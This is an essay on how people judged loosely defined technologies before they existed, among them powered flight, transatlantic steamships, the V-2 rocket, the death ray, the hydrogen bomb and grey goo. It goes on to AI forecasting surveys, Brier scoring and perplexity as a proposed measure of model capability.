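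The need for more power was also less of an obstacle than it sounds. Since $l$ grows as the cube root of weight, the power needed per pound grows only as the sixth root of weight. A machine thirty times as heavy as a condor needs about 1.8 times as much power per pound, and by Chanute's figures the lightest steam engines had improved more than sevenfold in about four years. He thought motors weighing 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower might be enough, and the Wrights' petrol engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

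Newcomb did state some of his assumptions. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* cites a 1906 book in which he says that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical flying machine. By then the Wrights had flown one built from spruce, cotton and steel wire, and run on petrol, so his claim was false even under the conditions he stated. He had overlooked the number of ways in which people could combine what they already had, more than any future discovery.

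He was also more careful than his reputation suggests. The line most often quoted against him, that flight is "utterly impossible", has no known source. In the October 1903 article he compared flight to squaring the circle, but said that past experience did not necessarily mean flight was impossible. Eight weeks later the Wrights made four flights in one day, the longest 852 feet.

Much of the public agreed with the sceptics. HistoryNet describes people who were amused by would-be aviators because they believed flight was as impossible as perpetual motion. Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, few people believed a large machine heavier than air could ever lift itself. People who worked on flying machines disagreed. In a lecture of September 1901, which survives as HackerNoon's *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright said that wings were already good enough and engines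 light enough. He pointed to a machine, evidently Maxim's, that had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s despite weighing 8,000 pounds, 160 times LeConte's limit. It then crashed because its crew could not balance or steer it.

The real obstacles in 1901 were balance and steering, which Newcomb's calculation did not cover. He did ask how a pilot could stop. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage, in which the aeroplane slows down and falls "a dead mass". It was a fair question, and Chanute had listed safe landing among the unsolved problems. A pilot could land safely by keeping up speed until the machine was almost on the ground, as glider pilots were already doing.

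Newcomb was still sceptical in 1908, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908). Three years later Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) pointed out that his machine had required no new material or force. The law Newcomb relied on still holds. A loaded airliner carries so much weight per square foot of wing that it must take off at several times the Wrights' flying speed, which is one reason airports need long runways.

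### Atlantic steamships

In his 1903 article Newcomb noted that the same law favours large ships. A ship doesn't need speed to stay afloat. Doubling all its dimensions lets it carry eight times as much, but only quadruples the resistance it meets at a given speed. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had made this point in January 1836, while planning a steamship to run from Bristol to New York. Brunel's best-known opponent was Dionysius Lardner, a clergyman who wrote and lectured on steam power.

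Lardner lectured in Bristol that August. *The Steamship Great Western* (Farr, 1963) reports that Lardner used the coal consumption of mail steamers between Falmouth and Corfu to calculate that a steamer could go at most 2,080 miles before it needed more coal. The distance to New York was about 3,500 miles. An article in the *Edinburgh Review* the following year set out his case at length and stated the premise it depended on, that a ship's engines and coal consumption have to grow in nearly the same proportion as its size.

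If that were true, building a larger ship would be no help, because its extra coal would all go to its larger engines. On Brunel's view, at a given speed,

$$\text{range} = \frac{\text{coal carried}}{\text{coal burned per mile}} \propto \frac{l^3}{l^2} = l.$$

A ship twice as long could go twice as far. Increasing the range from 2,080 miles to 3,500 by size alone would require a ship about 1.7 times as long, with nearly five times the tonnage.

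Brunel's principle was correct, and people often credit it with refuting Lardner, but size can't be the whole explanation. *The Times* reported that Lardner's example was a ship of 1,600 tons, and Brunel's *Great Western* was smaller, at about 1,340. Lardner's data must also have been wrong. Brunel told the meeting that the old Corfu steamers could not be expected to average more than 7¼ miles an hour, while a modern ship could easily do nine or ten. If the coal lasts the same number of hours, the higher speed alone raises the limit from 2,080 miles to between about 2,600 and 2,900.

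The rest of Lardner's error was in his estimate of the coal needed. According to the report in *The Times*, his ship would need 1,348 tons for engines of 400 horsepower. (The report also gives his rule as 2⅓ tons per horsepower, which comes to only 933 tons, so either Lardner or the reporter made a mistake.) The *Great Western*, with engines of 450 horsepower, left Bristol on 8 April 1838 with 600 tons of coal and reached New York fifteen days later, having burned about three-quarters of it.

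The *Sirius*, a hired ship with slightly more than half the *Great Western*'s tonnage, had arrived from Cork that morning with her coal nearly gone. So even the smaller ship could make the crossing, and the larger ship's size gave her a safe margin of coal.

It is unclear how much Lardner ruled out. In the popular story, which Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* repeats, he called the crossing impossible. The Engines of Our Ingenuity says instead that he set a limit of 2,500 miles in 1835. In the most famous version, he said that people might as well talk of a voyage from New York to the moon. Farr places this remark in Liverpool in December 1835, but says only that someone recorded it. Farr adds that at Bristol, Lardner was not opposed to trying the voyage if people took great care.

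Scientific American defended Lardner. Its 1853 article *Scientific Papers—Dr. Lardner and Newspapers* insists that he had always thought the voyage practicable and had doubted only that a regular service could pay without a government subsidy. *Scientific Men Misrepresented*, from the same magazine, makes much the same point.

That defence is about half right. The *Edinburgh Review* article did not deny that a steamer might sometimes get across, and it called a permanent and profitable service highly improbable rather than impossible. But it called it "demonstrable" that a ship of any size would have to get 50% more work out of its coal than the best steamers then could. The *Great Western*'s voyages disproved this technical claim within about a year. The financial prediction held up better. The *Great Western* ran for eight years without a mail subsidy, but the Cunard company, which had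 one, outlasted the ship's owners.

Most of Lardner's audience at Bristol seem to have believed him, although investors had already subscribed £250,000 to the company that was building the ship. Farr recounts that the *Royal William* had already crossed from Canada in 1833, using steam for about 14 of her 19 days at sea. That crossing was a more useful clue than Lardner's calculation, because it gave anyone who knew of it reason to think that a purpose-built ship could do somewhat better, whatever they thought about the coal consumption of mail steamers in the Mediterranean.

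### The long-range rocket

British intelligence officers had much less evidence when they began to suspect, during the Second World War, that Germany was building a rocket to bombard London. In March 1943 they secretly recorded a captured German general who spoke of seeing huge rockets at a testing ground. By June they had aerial photographs of long finned objects at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, concluded that the rocket was real. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected a hoax to distract from something else.

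Jones describes the dispute in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). British rocket engineers mostly worked with cordite, a solid explosive that burned inside a steel tube. They assumed the Germans were using something similar, and some of their estimates of the rocket's weight were 60 tons or more. Cherwell had good reason to doubt that anyone could build and launch such a rocket in secret.

The choice of fuel makes a large difference because of how rockets gain speed. If $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the rocket's mass at launch and $m_1$ its mass when the fuel has run out, then without gravity or air resistance the rocket gains

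$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}.$$

To travel 200 miles, a rocket needs a speed of roughly 1,800 metres per second. Suppose its exhaust leaves at 2,000 metres per second. A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel in the tube that holds it, so the whole tube must be thick and heavy enough to withstand the pressure of the gas. If only a quarter of the launch weight is fuel, the rocket gains about 575 metres per second and lands some 20 miles away. A liquid-fuel rocket can carry its fuel in thin tanks and pump it into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber has to be that strong. If 70% of the launch weight is fuel, the rocket gains about 2,400 metres per second, which leaves a margin of about 600 for losses to gravity and air resistance.

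The Germans had chosen liquid fuel. Their V-2 rocket burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and fuel made up nearly 70% of its launch weight. It weighed about 13 tons and carried a one-ton warhead, so it was much smaller than the British engineers had pictured. The first V-2s to reach London fell on 8 September 1944. More than a thousand hit England, killing about 2,700 people.

The assumption about solid fuel was only part of Cherwell's case. In the autumn of 1943 his colleagues heard from Isaac Lubbock, an engineer working on liquid-fuel rockets in England, but Cherwell still expected the reports of a German rocket to come to nothing. He also thought that a rocket would be a needlessly expensive way to deliver explosives, and that Germany was more likely to send pilotless aircraft. Both points were sound. Pilotless aircraft, the V-1s, began to hit London three months before the V-2, and they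 carried a similar load far more cheaply. The historian Michael Neufeld has argued that the V-2 was a poor use of Germany's resources. But the Germans built it anyway, and Cherwell had relied too heavily on the assumption that they would choose the sensible weapon.

Churchill and his colleagues heard both sides on 29 June 1943 and decided to bomb Peenemünde although the experts still disagreed. Nearly 600 aircraft attacked it in August. To make this decision, they needed to know only that the Germans were testing some large weapon there, not its fuel, weight or range. But the RAF lost 40 bombers in the raid, and the bombs killed hundreds of foreign labourers who were there against their will.

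### Sceptics who were right

People who said that a machine couldn't work were sometimes right. Some scientists doubted that a new ship, the *Ericsson*, could compete with steamers by running on hot air. In 1853 the *Louisville Journal* dismissed their doubts by reminding them that Lardner had been wrong about the Atlantic. *Scientific American* defended both the doubters and Lardner. It reported that the *Ericsson* took about 73 hours of sailing time to get from New York to Alexandria, Virginia, even by her supporters' account, and that a steamer had taken 33. The doubters were right, and within a few years her owners replaced the hot-air engines with steam engines.

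Newcomb warned against reasoning that nothing is impossible because we have already seen many wonders. He cited an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to make it rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, but Newcomb compared it to blowing up the water in New York Harbor to bring on high tide. His warning was right, although his main example of something impossible was flight, which proved possible.

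Perpetual motion is the best-known case in which the sceptics have a sound argument. Ptak (2021) found an article in Scientific American from 1848 that discusses it together with flying machines, though its author did expect people to fly some day. The two ideas may have looked equally hopeless, but the arguments against them are very different. A machine that works in a cycle returns to its starting state, so the energy stored in it is the same at the end of each cycle as at the beginning. Energy is conserved, so

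$$\text{work done per cycle} = \text{energy supplied per cycle}.$$

If nothing supplies energy, the machine does no work. The argument applies whether the machine uses wheels, magnets or water, so an inventor cannot escape it by rearranging the parts or finding a stronger metal. It also covers designs that nobody has thought of yet. Its premise is the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested in a vast range of experiments. Newcomb's argument relied on an untested premise, that large flying machines would resemble small ones.

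The proof that nobody can square the circle, which Newcomb admired, is general in a similar way. It covers every possible construction with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Mathematicians have also proved that these tools cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. A method that goes back to Archimedes can do it with two marks on the straightedge, but this doesn't refute the proof, which applies only to an unmarked one. Lardner's limit on range also depended on conditions, such as the speed and coal consumption of the Corfu steamers, but these were easy to forget once he had expressed the limit as 2,080 miles.

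An exact figure can therefore be weak evidence against a goal if the reasoning behind it covers only one design. The goal itself may be loosely defined and still have strong evidence in its favour. Even without a definition of "a machine that flies a person", observers could see that birds are heavier than air, that people had landed safely in gliders, and that engines were getting lighter every year. "A machine that runs for ever without fuel" is just as loosely defined, but there is no similar evidence for it, and nothing in nature has ever come close to it.

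The loose definition left some borderline cases. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader's steam-powered machine rose about 20 centimetres with him on board and covered some 50 metres. Historians still disagree about whether that was a flight or a hop. Either way, it was evidence against LeConte's limit, since the machine and its pilot weighed several times that much.

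## How were loosely described weapons assessed before anyone could build them?

Newcomb and Lardner treated the limits of one design as limits on every design. An assessor can sometimes avoid this mistake by starting from the harm and asking what any device would have to do to cause it. British scientists did something like this in 1935 with the "death ray", and American physicists did it in 1949 with the hydrogen bomb. Since 1986 scientists have argued about "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had eaten every living thing. Nobody could build any of these when the arguments began, and people knew them mainly by their expected effects.

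### The death ray

In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the British Air Ministry, reviewed its work on air defence and found very little science in it. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, he warned the director of research, Harry Wimperis, that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless scientists found a new way to help. Rumours were also coming out of Germany about a deadly weapon that used radio waves. As Bushell recounts in *Tracking radar* (2019), a new committee under the chemist Henry Tizard asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the Radio Research Station, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins about rays that could cause "structural damage or functional derangement in enemy aircraft or their crews".

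"Functional derangement" is nearly as vague as "death ray", since it could mean anything from a headache to a heart attack. The scientists made it precise in stages. Wimperis had already discussed death rays with the physiologist A. V. Hill over lunch in October 1934. Physiology News reports that Hill suggested radio experts calculate the power needed to boil a kilogram of water. The problem that later reached Wilkins was to find the power needed to warm eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 kilometres. Purbeck Radar recounts that Wilkins guessed somebody wanted to give an airman a fever by heating his blood.

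A rough version of the sum shows why the ray failed. Eight pints of water weigh about 4.5 kilograms, and warming them by 7°F takes about 74,000 joules. If the heating may take ten minutes, the airman has to absorb about 120 watts, no more than a bright light bulb uses. But a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a huge sphere. If the airman absorbs everything that falls on one square metre, the transmitter needs

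$$P = 4\pi r^2 \times 120 \approx 4 \times 10^{10} \text{ watts}$$

at a distance $r$ of 5,000 metres. That is 40 gigawatts, several times what all the power stations in Britain could then produce. Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, gives about 5 gigawatts, for a smaller rise of 2°C and an aerial that concentrates its power a little. Elaborate aerials could have reduced the figure to hundreds of kilowatts, but no country could then produce that much at wavelengths of a few metres. Austin adds that the ray would have endangered its operators more than the pilot, who could simply have flown around the beam.

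The assumptions also strongly favoured the ray. According to Purbeck Radar, Wilkins found the required power impractical even for an airman with no metal around him, and a real airman would have been inside an aircraft that blocked much of the radiation. Small errors in the figures don't matter when a calculation favours a weapon at every step and the weapon still fails by a wide margin.

The result answered only part of the committee's question. It ruled out disabling a pilot by heating him with the radio equipment of 1935, but not a ray that interfered with an engine's ignition or one made of something other than radio waves. Lasers, for example, can now cause structural damage by burning through small drones at a distance. Still, the committee could stop worrying about a German radio weapon that disabled pilots with heat, and it had only needed an answer for the next few years.

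Post Office engineers had noticed in 1931 and 1932 that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception. Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* credits Wilkins with seeing that this might reveal where an aircraft was. He treated a bomber with 25-metre metal wings as an aerial that would pick up radio waves 50 metres long and send some of them back. Watson-Watt estimated that with an ordinary broadcasting transmitter, the echo from a bomber 8.5 kilometres away would have a strength of about a tenth of a millivolt per metre. Existing receivers could easily detect such an echo, even though it would carry less than a trillionth of the power per square metre needed to give the pilot a fever.

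Watson-Watt was "still nervous" that the calculation might be wrong by a factor of ten, but thought that even an error that large would not be fatal to the idea. The Air Ministry wanted a demonstration before going further. On 26 February 1935 an old Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver in a van picked up its echo. By Easter 1939 a chain of 20 radar stations covered the south and east coasts of England. The rumour about the death ray was false, but the calculations made to check it led to radar, a benefit nobody could have counted on.

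### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 American physicists knew where the energy for a hydrogen bomb would come from but had no design that worked. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Atomic Energy Commission was considering responding with a thermonuclear "Super" that would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen. The commission's memorandum to the president, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described the Super as a bomb that would obliterate 100 or more square miles. This defines the weapon by its effect, so it would cover any bomb that did as much damage.

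J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired a meeting of the Commission's scientific advisers in Washington on 29 and 30 October. In their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949), the advisers wrote that they could not estimate the cost because of "the vagueness of design and the uncertainty as to performance". They could not give odds for any particular model, and they thought only a full test would show whether one worked. But they judged that an imaginative and determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. This estimate covered the whole category, including designs that nobody had yet thought of.

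They were more definite about the damage. If the bomb worked at all, its makers could add more fuel, which was cheap, and get a larger explosion. The only limit was what an aircraft could carry, and a ship could carry much more. The majority considered a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The second pair of figures follows from the first by a standard rule. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows as the cube root of its energy $E$, so the area $A$ grows as the square of that:

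$$A \propto E^{2/3}, \qquad 100^{2/3} \approx 22, \qquad 1000^{2/3} = 100.$$

Nothing in this calculation depends on how the bomb works.

All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. They argued that the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, because a bomb with no upper limit on its destructive power might become "a weapon of genocide". They acknowledged the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but replied that an American Super would not deter it, and that America's many atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

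Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately, in stronger moral language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, since existing instruments would probably detect a test. The uncertainty about the design supported this argument, because a country would have to test a Super before it could trust the weapon to work.

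President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, mainly because his advisers believed that the Soviet Union could build one too. Within months, new calculations showed that the design the committee had discussed would almost certainly fail. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed a different design, which worked when tested in November 1952. Some of the committee's judgements applied to the new design better than others.

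| Judgement in October 1949 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Better than even chance of the weapon within five years | The first full test came in 1952, and a test of a bomb that an aircraft could carry in 1954 |
| 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs | The 1952 explosion released about 500 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb |
| No inherent limit on the size of the explosion | A Soviet bomb in 1961 released about five times as much as the 1952 test |
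| Smaller versions would be no economical alternative to atomic bombs | Hydrogen bombs much smaller than the 1952 device now make up most of the American arsenal |
| Not at all certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years | The Soviet Union tested one in 1955 |

The estimates of damage remained valid because they depended on the fuel and on what large explosions do to cities, and the new design changed neither. The judgement about smaller bombs failed because it depended on how hard a hydrogen bomb would be to make, which a better design could change. The five-year forecast also came true, but one success is little evidence that the forecast was sound, because it put the odds at only slightly better than even.

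The new design also changed what Oppenheimer was willing to argue. Shortly before the meeting, he had written that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, whose transcript Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he called the 1951 programme "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about that part of it. But the majority had objected to the destruction the bomb would cause, and a working design made this objection more urgent, if anything. Oppenheimer seems to have relied partly on technical doubts that the majority's statement hardly mentioned. In testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee's opposition had not been permanent and unqualified, but conceded that the statement opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort.

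It is harder to say whether the advice was good. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later judged it basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet bomb, thought that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Their disagreement was about how the Soviet government would have behaved, so knowing how destructive the bomb was did not settle it.

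### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler warned about machines that copy themselves. He imagined "assemblers", devices the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought this might start with a simple laboratory accident.

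The arithmetic of doubling makes the warning sound plausible, but the warning also needs a reason why an artificial replicator would escape the limits that hold bacteria back. All life on Earth weighs roughly $10^{30}$ times as much as one bacterium, and $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$. If a machine the size of a bacterium and all its copies each copied themselves every hour, with nothing to slow them down, they would together match the weight of all life in a little over four days. Some real bacteria can double in twenty minutes, yet they have not overrun the Earth in more than three billion years because they run out of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. Drexler argued that an artificial replicator would escape these limits because engineers could make it tougher than anything that had evolved.

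Robert Freitas, who also studies molecular machines, tried to find limits that would apply without a finished design. His *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) focuses on waste heat. Replicators would release heat as they took living matter apart and rebuilt it, so faster ones would warm their surroundings more and be easier to detect. On his assumptions about energy use, replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. He concluded that watchful authorities could detect any of the scenarios he examined early enough to respond. His calculation resembles the one for the death ray but is less certain, because he had to assume how much energy an unbuilt machine would use. His conclusion also depends on someone watching and having a defence ready.

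The best-known argument was about whether assemblers could exist. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003), prints four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms.

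Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) already did without fingers. Smalley took this to mean that assemblers would work like enzymes. He argued that they would then need water and could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. If they worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to discover for centuries.

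Drexler answered by describing a factory of computers, conveyors and positioning devices that would press molecules together in chosen places, with no enzymes or roaming "nanobots". Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that Drexler's method would work for very few reactions. He took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work. He also accused Drexler and his circle of scaring children, because nearly half of the thirty best essays he had read from a Houston school district assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

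Smalley was right to ask for the chemistry, but the lack of a working strategy in 2003 didn't show that nobody would ever find one. Nobody had a working strategy for building the hydrogen bomb in 1949 either. Drexler enjoyed quoting Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. Smalley's point about water also removed less of the danger than he implied. A replicator could do harm without making steel, as harmful bacteria do, although one that depended on water would share many of the weaknesses of living things.

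Drexler's reply gave little support to his original warning, because a factory with conveyors, though easier to defend as engineering than a swarm of artificial bacteria, is also much less likely to consume the biosphere by accident. In June 2004, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". He wrote that physical law did not forbid runaway replicators, but that factories could make the same products more simply, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult work of building a replicator. He now thought the main danger was what people would choose to make with such factories, including weapons. He also wished he had picked a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

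That argument is about incentives, and it is more convincing against accidental grey goo than against deliberate misuse. Freitas also thought that grey goo was very unlikely to arise by accident. But Chris Phoenix, who worked with Drexler on the technical paper behind Drexler's article, has said that somebody will probably try to make it on purpose eventually.

### On what standard did officials set grey goo aside?

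Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering studied nanotechnology for the government in 2003 and 2004. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at one workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some experts there were more concerned about nanotubes and other tiny particles, which already existed and might harm people who breathed them in. The final report of July 2004 was more cautious about ruling nanorobots out. It said the study had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry.

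The 2004 report set grey goo aside for lack of evidence and lack of effort, without proving it impossible. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study next, as long as dangerous work would show up in public first. It would have worked poorly for the V-2 rocket, whose designers did not publish their work in journals. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review of Drexler's factories by the foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that interviewees disagreed about whether a government could develop the technology in secret. But they agreed that, without a secret project, a careful observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be caught by surprise.

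Open Philanthropy also thought the British report had given the subject little attention. Only two of its pages discussed it, citing the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper Drexler wrote with Phoenix, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. In 2006 the US National Academies reviewed Drexler's calculations. They identified no specific technical flaw but did not trust the calculations to predict what future factories could do, and they recommended funding experiments. Nine years later, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus, and nobody it spoke to thought the letters had settled the matter.

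The judgement has held up well for more than twenty years as a decision about priorities, though it is still untested as a claim about physics. Nobody has built an assembler or a factory of the kind Drexler described. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still place the field in its early stages and complain that older, speculative papers dominate its literature. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites low investment as a reason for less urgency.

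In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise these bacteria, so they could spread with little to stop them. Nobody has made one yet, but they would fit Drexler's description of artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones. They would be living cells in water, unlike his machines, so Smalley's objections about fingers and dry chemistry don't apply to them. People who thought of the whole category as "nanobots" might not have looked for this danger in biology.

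### Comparing the assessments

The death ray and the hydrogen bomb were easier to assess than grey goo because somebody specified an effect that physicists could calculate without a finished design. Hill and Wimperis expressed a vague injury as a quantity of heat, and the Atomic Energy Commission specified an area of destruction. Drexler specified an effect too, but its speed depended on how fast an unknown machine could copy itself and what it could consume as raw material. He also proposed the mechanism, so critics could attack his warning by attacking his chemistry. The scientists who checked the death ray's mechanism in 1935 had not proposed it and had no reason to defend it.

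The evidence that changed people's minds also differed. A calculation was enough to end official interest in the death ray, while radar needed a calculation and a flight to win support. A new design ended doubts about whether the hydrogen bomb could work, but Truman had ordered work on it a year earlier because of what he expected from the Soviet Union. Drexler changed his mind about grey goo because he had thought of a better way to make things, not because of an experiment.

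These three cases can't show how often such assessments succeed. Even if all three assessments had been entirely correct, a method that is right only 40% of the time would do as well on three random cases about 6% of the time. These cases also weren't random. Historians remember the death ray because it led to radar, and the 1949 report because the bomb worked and Oppenheimer later lost his security clearance. Few people have written about the vague warnings that officials dismissed, rightly or wrongly, without calculating anything. The assessors were also unusually good, since few committees can call on Fermi and Rabi.

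## What do exact definitions and measurements gain, and what do they miss?

The physicists who assessed the death ray and the hydrogen bomb worked from a definite amount of heat or damage, but people who forecast AI usually begin with a phrase such as "human-level AI", and the date they give can depend heavily on its definition.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The definitions look almost the same, but the median date for occupations was decades later than the median date for tasks.

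The date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and writing notes. The researchers need not have contradicted themselves, because each of them answered only one version of the question. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so two large groups should have given consistent answers. One possible explanation is that the people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles.

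The exact wording made the problem with the forecasts visible, although it did not make them reliable. If the survey had asked about "human-level AI" and "full automation" without defining either, anyone could have explained the gap by saying that the researchers had different events in mind. The dates are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since 2023. But the gap is still a reason for caution when quoting a single date from such a survey, because a very similar question might have produced a very different one.

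### Forecasts that nobody can score

Loose wording also makes it hard to learn from old forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2013 had defended the use of undefined terms, ran into this problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), his study for Open Philanthropy of how accurate people had been about events ten or more years ahead. He found that many forecasts were too imprecise to judge and that forecasters had rarely given probabilities. I. J. Good's forecast about chess programs and the ultra-intelligent machine is also hard to judge, because he did not say how many years "very close" meant.

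The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, shows how much can depend on a loose word. If $p$ is the probability that a forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. She scores 0.01, which is excellent, if the judge thinks AGI has arrived, and 0.81, which is terrible, if the judge thinks it has not. Serious people hold both opinions today, so her score would mostly depend on who marked it.

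Some old forecasts are definite enough to check. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) asked experts to judge 1990s forecasts of the military technology of 2020, and found that the forecasts were quite accurate overall. This is some evidence that people can predict twenty or thirty years ahead, at least when a forecast extends research that has already started. It is weaker evidence about forecasting in general, because people who make definite forecasts may know more about their subject than people who make vague ones.

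### What perplexity measures

An exact measure also helps people who want to agree on a limit. In the OpenAI article *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

A language model works by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To measure its perplexity, testers show it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that really came next. If there are $N$ tokens, with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, then

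$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

The quantity $L$ is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 on one prediction and 1/8 on the next, its average loss over the two is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicts better has a lower loss and can compress text into less space, because likely tokens can have short codes.

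Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In the second stage, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks like writing working programs. Pachocki proposes to track the loss after pretraining, which OpenAI measures on part of its own computer code. If the loss $L$ uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

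| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further capabilities, which he does not claim to know |

One argument for using perplexity is that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, and no model could legitimately score much higher than 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores. Researchers have tracked perplexity since GPT-2, and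 it is still falling.

Pachocki also thinks that lower loss is the main source of new capabilities, including ones that nobody planned or knew how to test for. Older experiments by Du and co-workers (2024) support this view. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value, and then they began to improve. But the models in these experiments all shared the same data source, tokenizer and design, while rival companies' models differ in all three.

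### What an exact loss leaves open

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. The first is that companies are hard to compare, partly because their models can divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models can each compress the same text into 1,200 bits, so they predict it equally well. One divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first uses 1.2 bits per token and the second uses 1.5, so the second looks worse only because its tokens are longer.

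Microsoft avoided this problem when it published a loss of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft used OpenAI's test data with permission and that its model divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's does. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokens. They would still need a shared set of test data that none of them had trained on.

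Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so it is hard to say how large an improvement is. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. The model has removed more than a third of the error it could still remove if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but only about a tenth if it is 0.2. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible loss, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger increases in intelligence, so a limit would need finer steps in the range its designers know least about.

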